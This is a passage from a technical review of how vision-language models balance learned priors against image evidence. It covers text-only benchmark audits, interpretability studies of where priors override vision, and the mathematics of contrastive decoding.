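| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
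| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The corrected figures are much lower than 70 to 80% but still substantial. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images and worse without them, so its higher scores can't come from better guessing. The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every model and test. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points from the images. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

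The counts come from a procedure called B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it deleted 74 to 77% of the questions in three tests. Luck would account for much of this, since if three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

On the MicroVQA questions left after B-Clean, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected by chance with five options. Many of these questions therefore seem to have text that suggests a wrong answer. They are useful for testing whether an image can overcome a prior, but they aren't a neutral sample of questions that require vision. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

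### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers in its original training.

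This is strong evidence against the test, because it shows that a model given enough examples can learn patterns in the questions and answer options that reveal the answers. It is much weaker evidence against the models that lost, which may have used the X-rays but not known the patterns. The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 similar questions either. Changing the answer frequencies between training and test, as Agrawal and colleagues did, would make some of these patterns useless.

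### Asking a model to guess

On three of the tests, Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

An ideal observer would do equally well under both instructions, because knowing that the image is missing doesn't help to identify the right option. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, and that when it answers as if there were an image, it uses hidden patterns in the question that it doesn't use when guessing. Describing an imaginary image may serve as a reasoning step that retrieves the typical case the question was written about. Alternatively, a request for a guess could simply reduce the model's effort. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one model.

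Either way, asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer from the text, so test designers who use this method to find such questions will miss some. A prior measured by asking a question without its image may also depend on the wording, which is a problem for the priors in the log-odds experiments described earlier.

Recognising the test also seems to help. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the test, which suggests that the model had learned patterns in these tests or seen some of their questions in training. In the main comparison, the prompts for all six tests named the test.

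### The same test on models of late 2026

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including some of the strongest of late 2026, with and without images. Their 1,116 questions are about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, and the researchers had tried to remove or revise any that could be answered from the text alone. Every model did worse without the images. Of the 31,248 answers in each condition, 11,102 were correct with images (35.5%) and 6,570 without (21.0%).

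In 9.2% of the text-only runs, the model reported that the image was missing instead of answering. This rate varied greatly between models. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Correct with image | Correct without | Withheld an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 24.5 | 8.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
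| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 25.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3 | 15.6 | 0.5 |

The 9.2% probably understates how often models detected the problem, because Han and colleagues counted a guess with a warning as an ordinary attempt, and their prompt asked for a final answer.

Withholding answers also lowers the blind score, because each one counts as wrong. Without images, GPT-6 Astra attempted at most 580 questions and got about 222 right, or at least 38% of its attempts. Gemini 4 Argon attempted nearly all the questions and got about 32% right. So Astra's lower total doesn't show that it is worse at answering from text. It may have been good at recognising which questions could be answered from the text alone.

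Intern-S1 Pro lost almost nothing when the images were removed, but only because they had barely helped it. High retention can mean that the text is enough or that the model reads images poorly, and you can't tell which from the ratio alone. The total also calls for some caution because the question text differed slightly between the two conditions for ten of the 28 models.

The drop was proportionally larger on Korean exam questions. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) found that removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45% to 20% and GPT-5 mini's from 21% to 10%. Both models kept slightly less than half of their scores, compared with 59% for the 28 models together.

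This difference is due in large part to how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They began with about 68,000 and kept only those that four models had got wrong with the images. The two models' scores with images match those on an even harder subset of 627, which three more models had also got wrong. This filtering removes questions that are easy to answer from the text. GPT-5 mini's 10% is probably below chance, since most of the questions are multiple choice.

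Even after this filtering, some questions could be answered without their image. Lee and colleagues inspected the 60 that GPT-5 mini answered correctly from the text alone. In some, the text stated the decisive conditions, while in others the model could eliminate options or work out the answer from the form of the options.

### Whether a model ignores the image it has

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is there. Suppose the question's wording alone favours the right answer by 100 to 1, and the image multiplies those odds by 1,000. A calibrated model puts the odds at 100 to 1 without the image and 100,000 to 1 with it. It gives the same answer both times, as would a model that ignored the image.

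*Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Its method labels a model's answers by comparing those it gives with and without the image, but treats the label only as a proxy, because the output alone can't reveal whether the model ignored a picture. Asadi and colleagues likewise don't claim that models never use images. (Contrastive decoding compares scores with and without the image too, but does so at each word to change the answer.)

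A model's written explanation isn't much help in telling whether it used the image, since explanations of missing images look just like explanations of real ones. This also weakens Han and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers that models gave with the images present. Two AI models assigned a main cause to each error from the text of the response, and experts reviewed the labels. For the median model, 21.5% of the errors came from prior knowledge overriding the picture and 33.4% from reading it imprecisely. The split is plausible, but an error attributed to prior knowledge because the response cites a familiar mechanism may have started with a misread graph.

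Lan and colleagues ran a more direct test by covering the object in question. They took photographs that contained an object and asked seven open-weight models whether it was there: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B and 32B), Gemma 3 12B, InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B-D. On the original photographs from POPE, a test of object recognition, the models answered "yes" 93–99% of the time. Blacking out the object along its exact outline reduced this to 67–94%, and covering the whole rectangle around it reduced it to 44–84%.

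Those answers may be reasonable, since a black, glove-shaped area on a baseball player's hand is quite good evidence of a glove. Errors on the swap test are harder to excuse, because Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was always "no". Six of the models still answered "yes", at rates ranging from 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B).

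The rest of the scene must have pushed the models towards "yes", since a baseball field makes a glove likely. A language prior alone doesn't explain this, because the models showed little preference for "yes" or "no" when there was no image. Removing the whole image can't reveal a prior that depends on seeing the scene. Some of the edited photographs may have contained a second example of the object or traces of the removed one, so a perfect model might not score zero.

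Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much each answer depends on the relevant part of the picture. Zhang blurred the object named in the question and compared the model's probabilities for the next word before and after. The test covered LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Idefics3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL (7B and 32B) on three sets of perception questions. Depending on the model and the set, the probabilities barely changed for 40 to 97% of questions.

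The models were using the pictures in some way. In a check of 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of answers nearly unchanged, but blurring the whole picture left only 6% unchanged.

"Barely moved" is a looser standard than it sounds. Zhang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probabilities p before the blur and q after it is

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

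and counted an answer as insensitive if this was below 0.05. Suppose blurring lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 0.999 to 0.97 and raises "no" from 0.001 to 0.03. The divergence is only 0.026, so the answer counts as insensitive. But the odds have fallen from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, which means that the blur removed evidence worth a factor of about 31. The measure can miss large changes in evidence when a model is very confident.

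An answer can also be insensitive for good reason, since a blurred dog still looks like a dog. Zhang trained classifiers on the image encoders' output for 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive, and the classifiers told blurred pictures from clear ones 72 to 79% of the time. The models' most probable word changed in only 2 to 11% of these cases. Zhang concludes that the visual information fails to reach the output. However, blur can be detectable without changing the correct answer, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than the swap test.

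Insensitivity to the image did not reliably predict mistakes. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the least sensitive fifth of answers had an error rate of 10.5%, while the most sensitive fifth had no errors. But on MMVP, a set of questions about basic visual features, the least sensitive fifth was wrong less often (15%) than the most sensitive fifth (25%).

### Questions with several images

A model given several images can also rely on one and neglect the others. Removing every image wouldn't reveal this, because the model does use visual evidence. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee et al., 2026) therefore tested models with one image visible at a time.

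They first audited 32,688 questions from 19 public tests that give a model several images. After an initial filter, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol independently examined each question, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. The share reached 56% in MaRVL, where models check a statement against two pictures. Human reviewers agreed with the verdicts, and with each other, only about 82% of the time, so the verdicts involve some judgement.

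Cho and colleagues then gave 23 open-weight models questions with all the images, with one image and the rest greyed out, or with every image greyed out. They calculated how much of the benefit of the full set one image provides:

recovery = (accuracy with one image − text-only accuracy) / (accuracy with all images − text-only accuracy)

Recovery uses the retention formula with text-only accuracy in place of chance. Median recovery was 0.78 on questions the audit had rejected as answerable from one image or the text alone, and 0.18 on questions it had kept.

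Low recovery on the second group shows that those questions need several images, but not that models combine the images properly. To test this, Cho and colleagues looked at the wrong answers that models gave with every image visible. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 75 to 85% of these wrong answers matched an answer that the same model had given from a single image. Wrong options picked at random would have matched 46 to 53% of the time.

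A text prior could produce such matches by suggesting the same wrong answer every time. Cho and colleagues tested this by excluding wrong answers that the model also gave with no image visible. Between 66 and 69% of the rest still matched a single-image answer, compared with the 46 to 52% expected by chance, so a text prior doesn't explain the whole effect. Some of the remaining matches may come from models misreading a picture in the same way whether or not the others are visible, which would be a perception error.

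## Where in the network the prior wins

When a model answers "yellow" about a blue banana, either information about the colour never reached the point where the model chose its answer, or it did and the model failed to use it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, call the first a perception failure and the second a utilization failure. In this report's terms, the evidence was weak in the first case and underweighted in the second. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the model's answers alone, but with an open-weight model they can examine the steps between the image and the answer.

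### Probing, patching and steering

A language model is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer it holds one vector, the hidden state, for every token, including the picture's tokens. A layer may have 16 or 32 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately and seem to store much of the model's world knowledge. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector at the top layer, so information about the banana's colour has to get from the picture's tokens to that position.

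Researchers find out what a layer contains by training a probe, a small classifier, on the layer's hidden states, for example to tell blue from yellow. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it, as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) notes in a study of hazards on construction sites. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

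To test whether part of a network causes an answer, researchers have to change that part's activity and see whether the answer changes. In patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy hidden states from one run into the other. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the hidden states to favour one kind of answer.

### Blue inside, yellow outside

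If weak perception caused the blue banana error, a model's hidden states should contain less colour information when it answers wrongly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this in their ten models in two ways.

They first measured how far the hidden states for a recoloured object lay from those for the same object in its usual colour. Depending on the model, the average distance for correct answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for wrong ones. In six of the ten models the difference could easily have been due to chance, and in three of the other four the distance was larger when the model answered wrongly. Only in LLaVA-v1.5-7B was it larger for correct answers, as the perception account predicts. Probes could already identify the colour well a tenth of the way up the network and almost perfectly by the middle, and their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between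 the models' right and wrong answers.

The causal evidence is less direct. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the layer where the score of the picture's colour overtakes that of the usual colour, and replaced all the hidden states there with those from a picture showing the usual colour. This switched 60 to 84% of answers to the usual colour in the nine models tested. Almost all of the effect came from the picture's tokens, and replacing only the last token's state switched at most 1% of answers. But the copied states came from a picture of, for example, a yellow banana, so the visual evidence now supported the usual colour too. The experiment therefore shows that the answer still depends on the picture's tokens at that layer, but not how the prior overrides them.

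Steering helped only a little. The largest gain, 3.8 percentage points for InternVL2-8B, came from a very early layer. Steering that model at the overtaking layer gained 0.3 points or less. Adding a "recoloured" signal at an early layer is much like strengthening the evidence, which should help whether the original evidence was weak or underweighted.

### Vision by default, prior by override

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied how models answer from the prior when the question calls for it. They showed five models 469 recoloured objects and asked two questions about each, such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models did well on the "here" question. On the "usually" question they were right only 18 to 56% of the time, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture.

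Lietzow and colleagues kept the cases where a model had answered both questions correctly. The picture was the same for both questions, so something in the network must have switched the answer from one source to the other. They patched each attention head's output at the last token and found that only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a marked effect, and that most of these were in the second half of the network. They then ablated the heads that promoted the switch.

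| Model | "Usually" answers that flipped to the picture's colour | "Here" answers that flipped to the usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly report what is in the picture, whichever question they get. Earlier heads route information, and a few late ones write the colour word's score directly into the last token's vector. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads shift attention from the picture to the text when the question says "usually". In PaliGemma, they attend to the picture whether or not the question says "usually", but extract different information from it. Ablating MLP blocks had weaker effects in the same direction.

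The asymmetry comes partly from the method. Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by changing the question, which favours heads that respond to a word like "usually". When they selected heads by changing the picture instead, ablating those heads changed up to 40.6% of "here" answers. That is still less than the 68 to 96% in the main test, but it makes the use of vision look much less automatic.

Their data also exclude the blue banana error, because they dropped every case where a model gave the usual colour for the object in front of it. The same heads may cause that error by switching on when they shouldn't. Ablating them in the cases that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted as failures would test this fairly directly.

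Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used prompts with no instruction on whether to follow the picture or prior knowledge, such as the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the" with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B continue with "moon". With such pictures, LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred the usual word in only 27% of cases. Attention blocks tended to raise the score of the word that matched the picture, and MLP blocks tended to raise the score of the usual word, most strongly in the upper layers.

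Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured the model's knowledge, then changed their attention to the picture or the text. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this raised the share of usual answers to 74% or lowered it to 16%, depending on the direction of the change. In Gemma 3 12B, it raised the share to 83%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Suppressing the picture-favouring heads left accuracy on an ordinary object-recognition test unchanged, so they seem to matter mainly when the picture and the model's knowledge conflict.

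### Which source comes first

The studies roughly agree on where in the network the prior and the evidence compete. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues put the average overtaking point for colour at 36 to 71% of the network's depth, depending on the model. Lietzow and colleagues found that the decision forms over 7 to 16 layers, starting at 52 to 76% of the depth. Ortu and colleagues found that the attention heads they identified were concentrated in the final layers.

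Findings differ on whether the prior or the image takes effect first. Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B and found that the prior's answer tends to lead at first, and the image's answer overtakes it in the middle to late layers. Lietzow and colleagues instead found that visual information takes effect 3 to 19 layers before the prior. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures of oddities such as animals with extra legs and also found that the prior came to dominate late.

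Some of this is because the tools measure different events. The logit lens shows which word a layer's hidden state favours, though Ortu and colleagues warn that it can misrepresent what earlier layers hold. Patching shows when a hidden state is enough to change the final answer. The task also matters, because the answer the model gives must score highest at the last layer. That answer usually matches the picture in the colour tests and the prior in the leg-counting tests, so the two tasks will tend to show opposite orders even if the mechanism is the same.

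In a counting test with 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the normal ones correctly and only 6 of the altered ones. Zhou and colleagues copied the last token's state from the altered run into the normal run, one layer at a time. The effect was almost zero through the middle of the network, then jumped in the attention step of layer 27 of 36. Even at the output, where the swap carries the full effect of the altered picture, the log-odds moved by only 0.30 on average. That multiplies the odds by 1.35, whereas a clearly visible extra leg should multiply them by thousands.

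Whether a model follows the image or its prior by default may also depend on the question. Li and colleagues gave six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families 3,049 counterfactual images, with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it. The untrained models tended to follow the image for colour and size, and the prior for counts, weights, and places or times. The evidence for "vision by default" comes mostly from colour, where models tend to follow the image anyway. Lietzow and colleagues found the same pattern in a more varied set of scenes, but with only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

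Li and colleagues also replaced each image with a sentence that stated the same odd fact. When told to ignore the evidence, the models succeeded 69% of the time with both images and sentences. When told to follow it, they succeeded with 74% of the sentences but only 46% of the images. A lower weight on images can't explain the whole gap, because a sentence is also stronger evidence.

### What a successful steering vector proves

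Golovanevsky and colleagues built their steering vector by subtracting a model's hidden states for "What color are most strawberries?" from those for "What color is this strawberry?" Adding the vector switched 90 to 94% of colour answers from the prior colour to the one in the picture. The reverse vector switched only 46 to 57% from the pictured colour to the prior, which fits the idea that answering from the prior requires extra mechanisms.

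These figures aren't comparable with the 3.8 points that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues gained, though they look far better. Golovanevsky and colleagues steered only cases that the model initially got wrong. The models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered already got 84 to 88% of their test pictures right, so they had little room to improve. The vectors also came from different contrasts. A vector built by contrasting two questions may only signal which question was asked, without changing how much the model relies on a picture over a prior.

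Li and colleagues trained a single vector per model to control how much the model relies on the image. They scored a model as correct only if it could both follow and ignore the same image on demand. Models averaged 14.7% with written instructions and 37.7% with the vector alone. A random vector gave 5.9%, so the improvement depends on the vector's direction.

It is tempting to conclude that the direction which best describes the prior's effect is also the best one to steer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, tested this on InternVL3.5-8B, MiniCPM-V-4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B and Holo2-8B. The models had to locate an item in a screenshot after reading an outdated sentence about where it used to be. (That sentence is evidence in the prompt and not a learned prior, so the result carries over to the blue banana only by analogy.)

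Gong and colleagues compared models' hidden states with the outdated sentence in the input and with an irrelevant one instead. A small set of directions found from these matched pairs captured 50 to 64% of the difference on new examples, against 38 to 51% for directions found after shuffling the pairs. In 66 cases where the outdated sentence had misled a model, removing part of the change along the matched directions restored 60 correct answers. Using the shuffled directions restored 59, and a random edit of the same size restored 7. The two sets of directions affect behaviour similarly because they push the hidden states in much the same way on these examples. How well a direction captures an influence is therefore a poor guide to how well it will steer a model.

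### As the answer grows longer

The answers discussed so far have been a word or two long. In longer answers, the model also conditions on everything it has already written, and the picture's influence can change from one word to the next.

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, introduced a prompt dependency measure to track this. At each step they compute the model's probabilities for the next token twice, with and without the picture, keeping the text so far the same. The measure is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, usually the Hellinger distance:

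H(p, q) = √( ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 when the picture makes no difference and 1 when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. Suppose a model describing a kitchen gives "toaster" 90% and "fridge" 10% with the picture, but 20% and 80% without it. The distance is 0.54. If the caption has already mentioned someone making toast, the model might give "toaster" 85% even without the picture, and the distance falls to 0.05. The answer is equally correct in both cases, so a low distance isn't by itself a sign of error.

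In LLaVA's captions of everyday photographs, the measure fell as the text grew, while invented objects went from rare to common. Favero and colleagues took this as evidence that the model relies less on the picture as it writes, and designed a decoding rule, M3ID, to counteract it. This explanation is plausible, but captions also tend to mention the obvious objects first. The remaining objects are smaller and harder to make out, so errors might rise even if the picture kept its influence.

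Attention to the image declines partly because each head's attention adds up to 1. *Look on Demand* (2026) explains that every new text token therefore competes with a fixed number of image tokens. If all tokens received equal attention, 500 image tokens alongside 100 text tokens would get 83% of it. After 2,000 more tokens of reasoning, they would get 19%.

Reasoning models attend less to the image as they generate more text. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then falls steadily. In *Don't Blink* (2026), attention to the relevant part of the image had dropped by 57 to 91% by the end of the answer in Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. When models do look back at the image, they seem to look in the right places, according to *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal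 Reasoning* (2026).

Less attention to the image does no harm if the model's written reasoning already includes the visual details it needs. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the picture halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard visual maths problems only from 43.1% to 40.9%. That could mean the model was no longer using the picture by then, or that it had already written down the details it needed.

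*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) separates these possibilities by swapping the picture partway through, which makes the model's earlier reasoning wrong. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of questions about the new picture correctly when none of that reasoning was retained, but only 34.1% when all of it was. This shows that the model relied on its earlier reasoning even though the new picture contradicted it.

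Dilution can't be the main reason, because accuracy recovered to 85.4% when the question came in a new turn, with all the earlier reasoning still in the context. The model could evidently read the new picture but kept following its own text mid-answer. Pictures don't normally change mid-answer, so relying on its earlier text is usually sensible. It is risky when the first statement about the picture was a guess from the prior, because the model then treats that guess as an observation for the rest of the answer.

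### Which errors are failures of use

For the colour of a single, clearly visible object, the probes of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues make a strong case for a failure of use.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, extended the question to ordinary, cluttered photographs. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about an object's colour, material or shape, and used probes to check whether each model had encoded both the object and the right attribute. LLaVA had encoded both in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen in 70.0%.

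Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They covered each object in noise and measured how often the probe then reported no evidence:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound implies that it found none in about 69% of the noisy versions. If the probe detects at least that share of true absences, evidence was absent in at most 15.6 / 0.69, or about 22.5%, of errors. In at least 77.5% of errors, then, the model had the evidence but failed to use it. The corresponding minimum for Qwen is 61.0%. The bound assumes that the probe is no more likely to detect evidence falsely when it is truly missing than when noise hides it. That assumption would fail if the probe inferred "red" from recognising a fire engine.

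A model can also fail to use evidence for reasons other than its prior. These photographs contain more than 17 objects on average, and a model may describe the wrong one. Raising attention to the correct object fixed 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained.

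Counting errors are harder to classify. Li and colleagues trained an image generator, using only ordinary pictures, to redraw a picture from the top-layer hidden states of its tokens. For animals with an altered number of legs, 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures had the altered number, although Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B almost never gave it as their answer. Information about the altered legs was therefore still present at the top layer. But a generator can redraw five legs without counting them, so the result doesn't show whether the models had converted the legs into a number, which they must do to answer correctly.

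Zhou and colleagues examined errors where the model gave the usual count instead of the true one. A reliable probe found the true count at some middle layer in 49.8% of these errors for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In those cases, the model had counted correctly and the prior overrode the count afterwards. In the rest, the model may never have formed the right number. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) also found the true count early in the network, while the number the model went on to give formed only in the final layers.

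Li and colleagues limit their claim to coarse properties because earlier work had shown that image encoders discard precise textures and small objects, and their own redrawn pictures also lost fine texture. Zhang's probes also suggest some early loss. They distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones 86 to 91% of the time when the blur strongly affected the model's answer, and less often when it had almost no effect. Some apparent neglect of the image is therefore probably due to weak evidence from the encoder.

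Some apparent failures to use evidence may arise only at the output. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that a model can hold the right answer but lose it to an output bias, such as a preference for one answer option. If recalibrating the output scores closes the gap between the answer the model holds and the one it gives, there is no need to assume a deeper fault.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because researchers can't probe or patch a proprietary model from outside. *See, Think, Use* (2026) offers an alternative that needs only the model's responses. The model draws a box around every instance of the relevant object, and separately answers the question from a correct written description. If the boxes are wrong, the error counts as a failure to see. If the boxes are right but the answer from the description is wrong, it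 counts as a failure to think. If both are right but the model's original answer is wrong, it counts as a failure to use what the model saw.

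## Contrastive decoding and whether it restores the evidence

Contrastive decoding tries to make a model give more weight to evidence that it has but underuses. It is applied while the model writes its answer and needs no further training. The method runs the model again on a degraded or missing input and favours the words that the full input made more probable. Researchers have published many versions since late 2023, but much of the reported success came from a yes/no test on which crudely biasing the model towards "yes" does equally well.

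### Two runs for every word

Suppose a VLM is about to produce the next token of its answer. Contrastive decoding then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the picture, the question and the answer so far. This original run gives every token w a score, ℓ_o(w).
2. Run the model on the same question and the same answer so far, but with a degraded picture or none. This is the contrast branch, and it gives each token a score ℓ_d(w).
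3. Discard every token whose probability in the original run is less than some fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's probability.
4. Give each remaining token the score (1 + α)·ℓ_o(w) − α·ℓ_d(w), where α sets the strength of the correction and is often 1.
5. Pick the token with the highest score, or convert the scores into probabilities and draw a token at random. Add the token to the answer and repeat.

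The cut-off in step 3 keeps meaningless tokens from being chosen. Suppose the original run gives "yellow" a probability of 76% and "blue" 24%, while the contrast branch gives them 99% and 1%. A meaningless token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original run and 1 in a billion in the contrast branch. With α = 1, ranking tokens by score is the same as ranking them by the square of the original probability divided by the contrast probability. That gives 0.58 for "yellow", 5.8 for "blue" and 10 for the meaningless token, which would rank first if the cut-off hadn't removed it.

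The cut-off also limits what the method can repair, because it excludes any answer whose probability in the original run is less than a tenth of the top answer's, however large α is.

### What the subtraction does to the prior and the evidence

With the full picture, a model's log-odds between two answers are π₀ + βe, where π₀ is the prior, e the evidence strength of the picture and β the evidence weight. If the contrast branch returns exactly the prior, the corrected log-odds are

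(1 + α)(π₀ + βe) − απ₀ = π₀ + (1 + α)βe

Contrastive decoding raises the weight on the evidence from β to (1 + α)β and leaves the prior unchanged, although people often describe it as subtracting the prior.

The model that gave a good photograph of a blue banana half its proper weight answers "yellow" because, in natural logarithms, the prior contributes 4.6 for yellow and the photograph contributes only 3.45 for blue. Setting α = 1 doubles the photograph's contribution to 6.9 and leaves the prior's at 4.6. The model then favors blue by 10 to 1, as a calibrated model would.

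*BUZZY* (Roh, Park and colleagues, 2026) subtracts half of the model's text-only score from its score with the picture, which leaves ½π₀ + βe. This is half of π₀ + 2βe, the score under the usual rule with α = 1, so both rank the answers in the same order. When a model picks the top answer, halving the prior therefore has the same effect as doubling the evidence. A successful correction doesn't show whether the model had underweighted its evidence or had an overconfident prior.

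Doubling the weight on the evidence is correct only if β was 0.5. To bring the weight back to 1, α should be 1/β − 1. As a rough guide, the image weights that Basavaraj and Chandel fitted would require an α between about 0.1 and 0.7.

Contrastive decoding would make a calibrated model overcount its evidence. With α = 1, the murky photograph counts as 400 to 1 evidence for "blue" instead of 20 to 1, so the model answers "blue" at odds of about 4 to 1 when it should have answered "yellow".

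At the other extreme, doubling very weak evidence changes little. Doubling the small effect that Zhou and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's counting would multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 1.35.

The picture itself may also mislead the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 questions about objects that weren't in the photograph, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, traced some of these answers to a different object in the picture. In a subset of 136 errors, covering the object the model attended to most strongly corrected 23.5%, compared with 2.2% for covering an equally large area with no labelled object. Amplifying the picture's influence would tend to strengthen such errors.

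So far the contrast branch has returned the pure prior. If it keeps a fraction ρ of the evidence, the subtraction removes some evidence too, and the evidence term becomes

(1 + α − αρ)βe

With α = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.7 instead of 2. Blue then scores 5.9 against 4.6 and still wins. Blue loses only when ρ exceeds about two thirds, and at ρ = 1 the correction vanishes. Leftover evidence weakens the method but doesn't push the answer in the wrong direction.

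A distorted contrast branch can do that. A model shown visual noise might lean towards "no" or "unknown" whatever the question is. If b is the size of this lean in log-odds, the full result is

π₀ + (1 + α − αρ)βe − αb

The last term pushes the model away from the answer it favors on the degraded input. If the contrast branch favors "no", the model therefore answers "yes" more often, whether or not the evidence supports it.

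### Five contrast branches

The best-known versions differ mainly in how they build the contrast branch.

| Method | What the model receives in the contrast branch |
|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) | The picture with heavy random noise |
| Multi-modal mutual information decoding (M3ID) | No picture |
| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The clear picture and an instruction to act as a confused object detector |
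| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | Only the picture tokens that attract the least attention |
| Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) | Only the picture tokens that attract unusually high attention, with the rest set to zero |

SID and AvisC keep nearly opposite sets of image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, SID keeps the 100 least attended of 576 image tokens after an early layer, while AvisC keeps those whose attention is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

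M3ID's contrast branch comes closest to returning only the prior. The other methods' branches still use some information from the picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, compared the text that models write in the contrast branch with the text they write normally. For VCD and ICD, more than 30% of the image-related words were the same. This overlap is at best a rough stand-in for ρ, since shared words don't show how far the log-odds moved. They propose using an unrelated picture as the contrast, which reduced the overlap to about 0.11%. But the subtraction then also counts against whatever the unrelated picture supports, such as the word "blue" if it shows a blue car.

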